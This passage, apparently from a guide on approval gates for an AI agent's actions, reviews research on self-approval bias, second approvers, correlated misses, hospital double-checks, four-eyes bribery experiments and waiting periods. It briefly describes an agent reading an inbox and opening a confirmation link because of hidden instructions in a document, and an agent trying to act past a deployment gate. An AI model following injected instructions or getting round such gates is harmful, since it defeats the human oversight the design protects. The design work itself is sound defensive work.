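The size of the effect is also uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated a related experiment from 1995, in which some people learned which side they were on before reading the case and others afterwards. Those who knew beforehand settled less often, as in the original, but the difference was much smaller, and a statistical test comparing the evidence for and against an effect favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful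 because the difference was in the same direction. Outside the laboratory, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report self-serving judgements of fairness in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Requesters always know which side they are on before they read a proposal. Approving a request is closer to auditing than to bargaining, because an auditor accepts or rejects what someone else has prepared.

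Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards whoever had hired them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

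The effect was modest, but the setting may have made the auditors unusually careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a criminal conviction. The cases also involved no real client or fee.

In this experiment, some of the auditors also worked out their own answer before seeing the proposal, but this made no significant difference to how often they approved the accounts. It was tested because it might reduce bias: earlier research suggested that people are more willing to approve somebody else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

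Two further experiments are closer to self-approval because people had to reconsider a position they had already taken. In the first, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a company's buyer, its seller and an adviser to each. After advising their own side on the price, the advisers gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's true value. They earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of eight professors had set.

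The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's. Whether advisers earned a fixed fee, a share of the result or a chance of future business made no significant difference to these private estimates, although the groups were small enough that a real difference could have gone undetected.

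In the other experiment, every adviser earned a fixed $9, so they gained nothing by helping their side. The sellers' advisers still gave estimates averaging $16.5 million, and the buyers' advisers $11.3 million. When offered a bet, 57% of the advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the panel's figure, but only 25% were.

As well as looking for a financial interest, the firm should check whether an approver has already taken a side, and prefer one who has not. An engineer who has argued for a release for weeks may judge it too kindly even without a bonus, and asking the engineer to be objective may not be enough. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or a student. They were told to be fair and objective, but they still favoured the side they had been given.

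These experiments used questions with room for interpretation, such as the value of a company. Their results apply better to "Is this release ready?" than to "Does this account number match the invoice?", where an honest person has much less room to see what they want. None of the experiments measured how often people find slips in their own work, so the firm can't use them to get the miss rate for its calculation.

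### When the requester declares a conflict

A firm may let people with a conflict of interest take part as long as they declare it. For example, the manager could write "I own a share in this supplier" on a payment request before a colleague approves it. The colleague should then read the request more sceptically. Experiments on advice show two ways this can go wrong.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had better information. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Advisers in the second group exaggerated more when they had to disclose how they were paid. The estimators allowed for some bias but not enough, so disclosure left them with less money and the advisers with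 more. An experiment with house prices gave similar results.

Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate to offset the distrust they expect, or they may feel freer to mislead someone they have warned. Loewenstein and colleagues report support for both explanations, although a smaller group of advisers became more restrained after disclosure.

Disclosure may also make it harder for people to say no. In another experiment, participants chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the participant picked the worse one. Among participants whose adviser recommended the worse roll, 52% followed the advice when they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did so when the adviser disclosed it. Those who were told trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, partly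 because refusing would suggest that they thought the adviser was corrupt. An employee who has to approve something in which their manager has declared an interest could easily feel the same pressure.

Disclosure has worked better in some experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review studies in which it reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, faced penalties for bad advice or worked under a strong professional norm. They object that these studies made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. In ordinary work, an adviser can usually claim to have believed the advice, and often did believe it. Cain helped run the original coin-jar study, so he is defending his own results, but the objection is reasonable. An approver can prove that an account number is false much more easily than that a supplier was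 the wrong choice.

Evidence from medicine is mixed as well. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) cites research on laws that make public drug companies' payments to doctors. After one such law, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer branded drugs of several kinds, but also fewer generic ones, so it isn't clear that their choices improved. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments, but the companies paid larger amounts to fewer doctors.

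The firm should still collect declarations, but use them to choose a different approver instead of warning the usual one. The manager can declare the share in the supplier to the software, which then sends the request to someone with no stake in it who does not depend on the manager. That approver should also be able to decide in private. In the die-roll experiments, participants followed bad advice less often when they chose out of the adviser's sight, or when they learned of the conflict secretly from an outside source. If the manager is the only approver, nobody else reads the declaration before the payment goes out, so it can only help someone who examines the log later.

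### Separate people and separate channels

Some gates require the requester to confirm an action on a second device, such as a phone. This adds a second channel for consent, but the requester is still approving their own request.

A second channel helps protect against a stolen session. Without a further check, a thief who takes over the manager's logged-in browser session can request a payment and approve it in the same window. If the gate requires confirmation on the manager's phone, the thief must also get hold of the phone or trick the manager into confirming. The phone should show the payee and the amount, because a manager who sees only "Confirm payment?" might mistake the thief's payment for one of their own.

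The agent must not be able to use the second channel either. If the gate sends a confirmation link by email and the agent can read the manager's inbox, the agent could open the link itself, by mistake or because of instructions hidden in a document.

None of this removes self-interest, because a manager who wants to send money to their own account will confirm it on the phone as readily as in the browser. In the firm's figures, none of the 20 wrong requests came from a stolen account, so a second device would still leave 11 wrong actions unless reading the request again helped the manager spot another of the agent's mistakes.

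If the owner and the manager both approve payments through the same login, anyone who steals it can give both approvals, and nobody can tell from the log who approved what. Separate logins don't help much if the manager can reset the owner's password or register a new phone in the owner's name. When the manager stands to gain from a payment, the owner should approve it from a device and an account that the manager cannot control.

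## Adding a second approver

In the five-person firm, a second approver could stop some of the five bad requests a year that requesters want to go through, as well as some of the agent's 15 mistakes.

How well this works depends on how many people must consent, who picks them, whether they see each other's answers and who can overrule them.

### How GitHub handles it

Many software teams store and release their code through GitHub, which can hold a deployment until a person approves it. It can hold an AI agent's deployment in the same way. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an administrator defines an "environment", such as a live online shop, and lists up to six people or teams as its required reviewers.

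Despite that name, only one of the listed reviewers has to approve. A longer list makes it more likely that somebody is free but doesn't add a second check. It may even weaken the gate, because an engineer in a hurry can take the request to whichever reviewer reads least carefully. A team takes up only one of the six places, so many more than six people may be able to approve.

GitHub introduced an optional ban on self-review in October 2023. Before then, according to its announcement, *Actions*, a required reviewer could start a deployment and also approve it. With the ban switched on, the user who starts a deployment cannot approve it, even if they are a required reviewer.

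This ban applies only to the account that started the deployment, so if an agent starts it from its own account, the engineer who instructed the agent can still approve it. The firm could keep anyone who instructs the agent off the list of reviewers. It could also write a custom rule that lets an outside program decide whether a deployment may proceed, and have that program look up who gave the instruction.

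By default, administrators can bypass all of these rules and force a deployment. The firm can switch this off, but anyone who can do so can presumably switch it back on, so the owner should hold the administrator's account.

GitHub makes the gate harder to get around by withholding the environment's secrets, such as the password for the live database, until a reviewer approves the job. An agent that ignores the gate won't have the password unless somebody has stored a copy elsewhere.

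With the self-review ban on and the bypass off, one person must start a deployment and another must approve it. The person who starts it may never look at what the agent has prepared, although GitHub describes this as review by more than one person. A firm that wants two people to read the same proposal could split the deployment into two steps, each with its own environment and reviewers.

### The EU's two-person rule

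Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two-person confirmation for one narrow use of AI, remote biometric identification. This includes software that picks a person out of a crowd by comparing camera images with a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

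In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the requirement does not apply where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the category that includes remote biometric identification, so the two-person rule is not yet in force.

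The firm's payments and deletions fall outside this rule, but its wording is a useful model. It requires two people who can judge the match to verify it separately, which is more than collecting two signatures. It doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer, and it doesn't exclude people with a stake in the result. Recital 73, which explains the rule, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two.

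### How often two people miss the same error

Suppose that person A misses a certain kind of error with probability pA, and person B misses it with probability pB. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is pA × pB. But people often fail on the same cases, such as a forged letter that looks genuine. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a proposal for grading the independence of AI audits, allow for this with a second term:

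P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two people's misses. It is 0 if A missing an error doesn't change the chance that B misses it, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. The square root measures how much the two people's results vary from one error to the next, and ρ sets how much of that variation they share.

If each person misses 40% of the agent's mistakes, the square root is 0.24. The chance that both miss a mistake is 0.16 when ρ is 0, and 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28 when ρ is 0.5.

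The same figures can be applied to the firm, where self-approval left 11 wrong actions a year. The requester still misses all five of their own bad requests. Suppose the second approver misses 40% of those as well as 40% of the agent's 15 mistakes. The number of wrong actions that go ahead is then:

15 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.4 with no correlation

15 × 0.28 + 5 × 0.4 = 6.2 with a correlation of 0.5

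| Who reads the proposal | Agent's mistakes that go ahead | Requester's own bad requests that go ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester only | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Second person only | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Both, ρ = 0 | 2.4 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Both, ρ = 0.5 | 4.2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Both, ρ = 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The "second person only" row describes a GitHub deployment whose requester never looks at the agent's work. Having the requester read it too would stop up to 3.6 more wrong actions a year.

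Correlation affects only the agent's mistakes, because the requester catches none of their own bad requests. It is generous to assume that the second approver catches three of those five requests. If the second approver knew too little about the work to catch any of them, the totals would rise to 7.4 and 9.2.

Adding a second approver also helps little if both people are inattentive. If each missed errors as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands, more than 15 of the 20 wrong actions would go ahead, compared with about 18 under self-approval, even if the two people's misses were uncorrelated.

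### What a third approver would add

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering to show how correlation can arise. In this model, some errors get past everybody for a shared reason, and each reviewer independently misses some of the rest. The firm's figures at ρ = 0.5 fit a case in which nobody would notice a quarter of the agent's mistakes and each person misses a fifth of the others. One person then misses 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40% of the mistakes, and two people both miss 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2² = 28%, as before.

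Under this model, a third approver reduces the joint miss rate only to 25.6%, which stops about one more agent mistake every three years. However many people the firm added, 3.75 of the agent's mistakes would still go ahead each year. If the third approver judged the requester's own bad requests independently of the second, they would have more effect on those, and the total would fall from 6.2 to about 4.6.

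The firm shouldn't take the 3.75 too literally. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the same correlation can arise when fewer errors are invisible to everyone, so the model gives the worst case. Even so, if a forged letter would fool everyone in the office, calling the supplier's old number would probably help more than adding another reader.

A related formula converts a group of reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

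effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

In this formula, which comes from survey sampling, n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Correlation makes the share of reviewers who miss an error vary more from case to case, and the effective number is how many independent reviewers would produce the same variation. With a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers count as 1.33, six count as 1.71, and no number of reviewers counts as more than two.

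The formula is particularly useful for a firm considering AI models as extra approvers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. They caution that these judges were scoring text, not auditing actions. Still, a second model that approves what the first one proposed may add much less than an independent approver would, especially if both models come from the same developer.

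Different people working apart can also make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, all written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. Some inputs are hard for everyone. A fixed software rule avoids many of these shared weaknesses, because a convincing letter doesn't make two account numbers harder to compare. But the rule catches only the problems its author thought to check for.

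### Double-checking in hospitals

The largest body of evidence about second approvers comes from nursing, because many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer before seeing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse has already shared information that can influence the second, for example by saying "This is 5 milligrams, isn't it?"

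For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses in a children's hospital giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a primed check for 3,296 of them and an incomplete check or none for 231. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check.

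Where policy required a double check, it made no significant difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (odds ratio 0.89), but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses (odds ratio 0.71), and the errors that occurred were potentially less severe.

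These results can't settle whether independent checks work, because there were almost none to measure. Westbrook and colleagues in effect tested primed checks, and even for those the comparison group was small, at 231 doses. The better result for voluntary checks is also hard to interpret. Nurses who ask for a second look may have a specific doubt for a colleague to examine, or they may be more careful and would have made fewer errors anyway.

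Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The firm's agent makes 1,000 requests a year, so second approvals that took as long would take about 13 working days. With a correlation of 0.5, the second approver stops 4.8 more wrong actions than self-approval does, or one for about every 22 hours of checking. That time is well spent if it stops a $48,000 payment to a thief, but far too much to spend stopping a $15 refund. If the firm required a second approver for only the 100 most dangerous requests, the total time would fall to less than 11 hours.

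*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review of 13 studies, did not settle the matter either, because it found the evidence insufficient. Koyama and colleagues judged three of the studies to be of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 looked at whether double-checking changed how much harm patients suffered.

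The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which issues safety advice to hospitals, objected when the review first appeared online in 2019. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP agreed that most of the studies were weak but noted that all seven that had tested for an effect found fewer errors with a double check. It also counted two good-quality studies as favourable, while the review had counted only one. In one of the two, a randomised trial with simulated patients, pairs were better than single nurses at noticing a wrong vial. Pairs were also better at catching a dose miscalculated for the patient's weight, which was a harder error, but the difference was smaller.

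Seven results in the same direction are some evidence, but weaker evidence than they seem if the studies are small or share the same flaws. ISMP's advice doesn't depend on how strong this evidence is. ISMP recommends independent double checks only for selected high-risk tasks, because people who have to check everything run out of time and start to check superficially. It also says hospitals should first consider stronger measures, such as barcode scanners and software that blocks an impossible dose.

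Nurses often have practical reasons for skipping a double-check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms made checks harder to do. Sometimes no second nurse was available, or the nurses thought the risk was too low to need a check. Software can at least prevent skipped checks by blocking the action until the check is done. It can also make the two checks independent, which they almost never were on the wards, by hiding the first approver's answer from the second.

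The hospital evidence applies mainly to the agent's 15 mistakes. Both nurses normally want the patient to get the right dose, so these studies provide little evidence about a requester who wants the wrong payment to go through.

### Whether the second approver should see the first answer

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had 198 people work in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match one piece of information with another than when they had to combine and interpret several. The experiment doesn't show how much better a pair is than one person.

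*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared pairs with people working alone. Participants searched images for rare targets, in a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one partner after the other.

In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. Neither inspector put in less effort than people working alone. The teams found more targets than people working alone but raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching. Second inspectors found as many targets as first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and the teams still found more targets than people working alone.

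Showing the second person the first approver's answer saves time and may prevent some needless refusals, but the second person searches less. The effect depends on how reliable the first person is. Cymek describes an earlier experiment with documents in which people who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable checker did not. A firm may therefore get the least from its second approver when the first is known to be reliable.

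Breast screening has used two readers for years, with mixed results. Cancers are easy to miss because radiologists find only about three to five per 1,000 screenings. According to Cymek's summary of the research, some studies found that two radiologists detected slightly more cancers than one, while others found no difference or that extra false alarms outweighed the gain. In one study, second readers who didn't know the first result were marginally better at finding cancers than those who did and raised slightly more false alarms, much as in Cymek's experiments.

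The firm's approvers also look for something rare, since only 20 in 1,000 requests are bad. But a radiologist's false alarm can put a healthy woman through a frightening further test, while a needless refusal usually means someone has to explain a payment. The firm can therefore accept more false alarms to catch more bad requests, at least on its most dangerous actions.

A second opinion can also change how much people trust an AI system. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's predictions, which were right for 15 of the reviews. Some people also saw another person's judgement, made without seeing the model's prediction.

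People who saw a second opinion followed the model less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more often when it was right. These effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer to decide and were more confident in the decisions they got right. A further experiment with 516 people gave similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI model.

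In one group, these second opinions agreed with the AI model on only 30% of the reviews, so they can't have been right much more than half the time. But Lu and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy even when the second opinions agreed with the model on 77% of the reviews.

In a third experiment with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once relied less on the model's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the model. Like the voluntary checks in the hospital, this suggests that a second look is most useful when somebody has a reason to ask for it. The firm could keep its fixed rule for large payments and add a button that lets an approver send a doubtful request to a colleague. The button can't replace the rule, because a self-interested requester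 would never press it.

Hiding the first approver's answer is not enough to make the second approver's check independent. If the screen shows the agent's account number next to a tick, the second approver will probably agree with it. The gate could instead require the approver to type the number from the supplier's contract, and the software could compare the two. This works for facts that someone can look up, but it is less promising for matters of judgement. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, auditors who worked out their own answer first were about as likely to approve a client's accounts as those who didn't.

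### Less effort when people share a task

People may take less care when they know somebody else is checking too. Psychologists call this social loafing. It's a particular risk when people monitor automated systems, because most of the time nothing is wrong.

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automated system had failed to report, and just as likely to follow an instruction from the system that contradicted their other information. People trained to recognise these errors followed fewer wrong instructions but still missed just as many unreported problems.

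Cymek's earlier work, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), suggests one cause and a possible remedy. Participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. But participants who expected feedback on their individual performance worked about as hard as people working alone, and their teams did find more failures.

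At the firm, if sharing the task cut each person's catches by a quarter, their miss rate would rise from 40% to 55%. With a correlation of 0.5, 9.1 wrong actions a year would then go ahead, much closer to the 11 under self-approval than to the 4.4 with two independent, fully attentive people.

A wider review, *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023), found nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people were no better than one at detecting errors in any of them, though most of the studies were only of fair quality. The review predates Cymek's 2024 experiments, in which teams did better. Cymek also cites two experiments on chemical production in which pairs found more defects than people working alone.

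It seems likely that a second checker can help but often doesn't, depending partly on whether each person feels responsible for their own answer. Recording an approval as "Approved by the finance team" encourages people to rely on each other. The firm should record each approver's decision under their own name and tell them individually when they have let a bad request through. With only about 20 bad requests a year, real mistakes won't provide much feedback, which is one reason to add seeded errors.

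### Whether two people are harder to bribe

Many organisations use a second approver mainly to guard against corruption. The requirement that two people agree is called the "four-eyes principle". The argument for it is that if half of all officials would take a bribe, and two officials decide independently, both will take it only a quarter of the time.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with a game. One player could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then favour the briber in return, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public was either four other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders, which lost part of a donation.

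In some groups, two officials decided together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they disagreed again, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they still had not agreed, the honest choice stood, so either official could block the deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded more often with two officials than with one. Schikora's analysis of the messages suggests this was partly because arguments about profit dominated the discussions and crowded out concern for the people who would be harmed. The same players also stayed together for ten rounds, and pairs seem to have been better at realising that returning favours would keep the bribes coming.

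Other experiments also give the four eyes principle little support. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put two people on the briber's side instead of the official's. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts three experiments of this type, two of which found more corruption under the rule and one less. The one that found less appears to be Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's, which doesn't test whether two officials are harder to bribe than one.

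However, both of Schikora's officials received money from the bribe. In a sign-off gate, that would be two people approving their own request. The game is therefore a reason for the firm not to choose a second approver who shares the requester's bonus. It is much less informative about an owner who would lose money if the manager's false expenses claim went through.

The officials could also talk before their final decision, and they knew they would be working together again. A gate can remove the first condition by collecting both answers before either person sees the other's. Working together again is hard to avoid among five colleagues, but the firm can at least have the software assign the second approver, at random if several people qualify, so that the requester can't choose a friend. None of the three bribery experiments shows how well these measures work.

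### When the approvers disagree

Letting either approver block an action also stops more good requests. Suppose each approver wrongly refuses 2% of the firm's 980 good requests a year, and their errors are unrelated. One approver would block about 20 of them, and two would block about 39. Requiring both to agree is still better than letting either approve an action alone, because a self-interested requester could then approve their own request.

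A second approver who refuses a request should return it with a reason, so that the requester can supply a missing document or correct an amount. The new version should show the earlier refusal and go back to the same approver. Otherwise a requester could resubmit an unchanged request to different approvers until one approved it.

Discussion can help settle an honest disagreement, but it can also silence the person who is right. In the simulated drug trial that ISMP discusses, some less experienced nurses suspected an error, but a more experienced colleague talked them out of acting on it. Zhao and colleagues also cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. The gate should therefore record both answers before the approvers talk, and only the person who refused should be able to withdraw the refusal.

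Sometimes an approver's refusal is plainly wrong and they won't change their mind. Someone else then needs the power to overrule it. That person should have no stake in the action and no part in requesting it, and should give a written reason. The software should notify both approvers.

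## Setting a waiting period

A small firm may have nobody suitable to act as a second approver. A waiting period requires less work from people, because the action goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. At the five-person firm, 11 wrong actions a year go ahead under self-approval. A delay would stop only the ones that somebody cancels before it ends.

### Three ways a delay can help

During a waiting period, someone other than the requester may notice a problem with the request. For example, the owner might see a pending payment to the manager's own account and cancel it. This check can work even when people approve their own requests, but only if others hear about the request, can tell what is wrong with it and can cancel it without the requester's agreement.

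The requester may also have second thoughts. A manager who approved an invoice in a hurry might notice a wrong digit the next morning, or decide that the firm should dispute the bill. This can happen under self-approval too, if the mistake was honest, but a delay probably won't change the mind of someone who planned to steal from the firm.

A waiting period can remove what a self-interested requester stands to gain, even if nobody examines the request. An executive who knows that next month's results will be bad can avoid a loss by selling shares today. If the sale has to wait until the results are out, the price will already have fallen, and knowing early gains the executive nothing. This only works when the gain depends on acting before other people learn something. A delay has no such effect on a false expenses claim for $1,200, which is worth the same whenever the bank pays it.

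### Choosing the length

Suppose that people find problems at a constant rate, so that in each hour they catch the same fraction of the problems still undiscovered. A wait of length t then catches this share of them:

share caught = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Here m is the mean time to discovery and e is about 2.718. If m is 24 hours, a one-day wait catches 63% of the problems and a three-day wait catches 95%. Of the 11 wrong actions that self-approval lets through, about four would still go ahead after a one-day wait. The table also gives the number left when discovery is slower.

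| Length of wait | m = 1 day | m = 3 days | m = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 day | 4.0 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| 3 days | 0.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 7 days | under 0.1 | 1.1 | 8.7 |

The last column shows what the firm could expect if the owner noticed problems only when reading the monthly bank statement. Even a week's delay would then stop only about two wrong actions a year. Getting people to look sooner would help much more than making the wait longer.

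The firm can estimate m from its own past mistakes. Suppose staff discovered the last five wrong payments after 2, 5, 9, 30 and 74 hours, a mean of 24 hours. A one-day wait would have caught three of the five, about as many as the formula predicts, and a three-day wait would have caught four, slightly fewer than predicted. The firm should leave out any mistake that came to light only because the payment went through, such as one a supplier reported when the money failed to arrive, because nobody would have discovered it during a wait.

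An estimate like this is likely to be too optimistic, because the list omits mistakes that nobody ever found. If colleagues could recognise only half of the 11 wrong actions, a one-day wait would leave 7.5 instead of 4, and even the longest wait would leave at least 5.5.

Discovery also rarely happens at a constant rate. A 24-hour wait that begins on Friday evening ends before anyone is back at work, so the gate should count working hours. If a colleague reviews all pending payments every Friday, a one-day wait will include that review for only about one request in five, while a full week's wait will include it for every request. In that case the firm should base the wait on the date of the next review instead of the formula.

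If nobody else checks the request during the waiting period, only the requester can stop the action. If requesters withdraw one in ten wrong requests after a delay, 9.9 of the 11 wrong requests remain. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and it may be too high when requesters act out of self-interest.

A waiting period is like a second approval that colleagues can give by doing nothing. This takes little effort, but ignoring a notice has the same effect as reading it and agreeing. Notices about every refund would soon cause the same fatigue as constant approval prompts. The gate can at least record whether anyone other than the requester opened the notice before the period ended.

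### Weighing the delay against its cost

Every day of waiting also delays the 980 good requests. With a mean discovery time of one day, the first day of a wait stops about seven wrong actions a year, the second 2.6 more and the third 0.9 more. The delay from each day does the firm the same harm, so at some point another day does more harm than it prevents.

Suppose each wrong action costs the firm L dollars, each day's delay costs c dollars per good request, and the firm has W wrong actions and N good ones. The wait with the greatest net benefit is then:

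best t = m × ln(W·L / (N·c·m))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the best choice is no wait at all.

If each wrong action causes a loss of $4,800, each day of delay costs $5 per request, and the mean discovery time is one day, the best wait is about 2.4 days. If the delay cost rises to $20, the best wait falls to one day. If the delay cost is $5 but the mean discovery time is 30 days, any wait costs more than it saves. The first day of waiting would prevent about $1,700 of losses in a year and cost $4,900.

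The firm can do better by delaying fewer requests. Suppose it delays only the 100 most dangerous ones, which include eight of the 11 wrong actions, and lets the other 900 go out at once. With the original values of $5 and one day, the best wait for the delayed group is about 4.4 days. These figures treat all losses as equal and assume that the cost of waiting grows steadily. The second assumption is wrong for an invoice with a due date, since a four-day wait costs almost nothing if the invoice is due in two weeks but may cost a late fee if it is due tomorrow.

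### Delaying new software packages

Software provides the clearest case for waiting while others check for problems. Most programs rely on packages of code that other people write and publish. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a harmful new version, and automatic tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. As a defence, Woodruff (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, argues for installing a new version only after it has been public for some minimum time.

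Of ten such attacks that Woodruff examined, eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of the tools that offer this delay. A seven-day wait would have protected projects that used it from those eight.

If attacks were discovered at a constant rate, finding eight in ten within seven days would imply a mean discovery time of about 4.3 days, and a three-day wait would catch only half of them. In practice, three days may catch more. Simon Willison, who summarised *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* on his blog, writes that attackers often have only a few hours before someone spots the problem. If most attacks are discovered very quickly and a few take much longer, the constant-rate formula fits poorly, so a short wait would catch most attacks and even a much longer one might miss the rest.

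Ten attacks is a small number, and the count leaves out any that nobody has discovered. It also shows only what a delay would have blocked, so comparing projects that waited with similar projects that didn't would give stronger evidence.

Toolmakers have nevertheless adopted the idea quickly, without agreeing on a length. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default. Snyk, a security company, applies a fixed 21-day wait to its automatic upgrades. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before it updates an extension. Each toolmaker has to weigh the risk of harmful updates against the delay to useful ones. None of these figures seems to be based on measurements of how long harmful updates take to be discovered.

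An AI agent that installs packages can use these settings unchanged. A firm whose agent writes software could hold every new package version for a week, with exceptions for urgent fixes. The evidence applies less well to the firm's other actions, which fewer people examine. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes the delay as a window in which detection tools and community reports can identify a malicious package. Many users and several security companies examine a popular package, but at best one or two colleagues might glance at the firm's payment to a supplier.

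*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that projects that wait rely on others to install the harmful version first and suffer the damage. If everyone waited a week, some attacks might go undetected for a week longer. The objection is weaker where automatic scanners find the problem, since they can examine a package that nobody has installed. Woodruff's count of windows doesn't show how many attacks are found in each way, which would settle much of this argument.

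When a private action is put on hold, the firm has to arrange for someone to review it, because nobody else will have tried it first and found a problem. A pending payment, for example, harms no one until the bank sends it, so no victim can raise the alarm during the wait.

In one of its uses, Dependabot counts the waiting period from the date of the underlying code change instead of the release date, so a version whose code is 100 days old passes a seven-day wait even if its author released it yesterday. A sign-off gate should count from when it sends the notices and ignore any date that the requester or the agent supplies. VS Code's delay applies only to automatic updates, so a user can skip it by pressing the update button. A firm that delays its agent's payments but lets the manager make the same payments by hand has a similar gap.

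### Delaying payments

In some countries, the law lets a bank hold a payment that it suspects is fraudulent. The requester doesn't control this delay, but it only begins if the bank suspects fraud. A payment from the firm to its own manager may look ordinary to the bank, and so may a payment to a long-standing supplier's "new" account. The firm needs its own waiting period for such payments.

During that wait, the firm should contact whoever is most likely to know that the payment is wrong. For example, before the firm pays $48,000 to a new account, the software could send the details to the supplier using the phone number or email address in the original contract. The supplier would recognise a forged change of bank details at once. One working day would then usually be long enough, because the supplier only needs to read a message.

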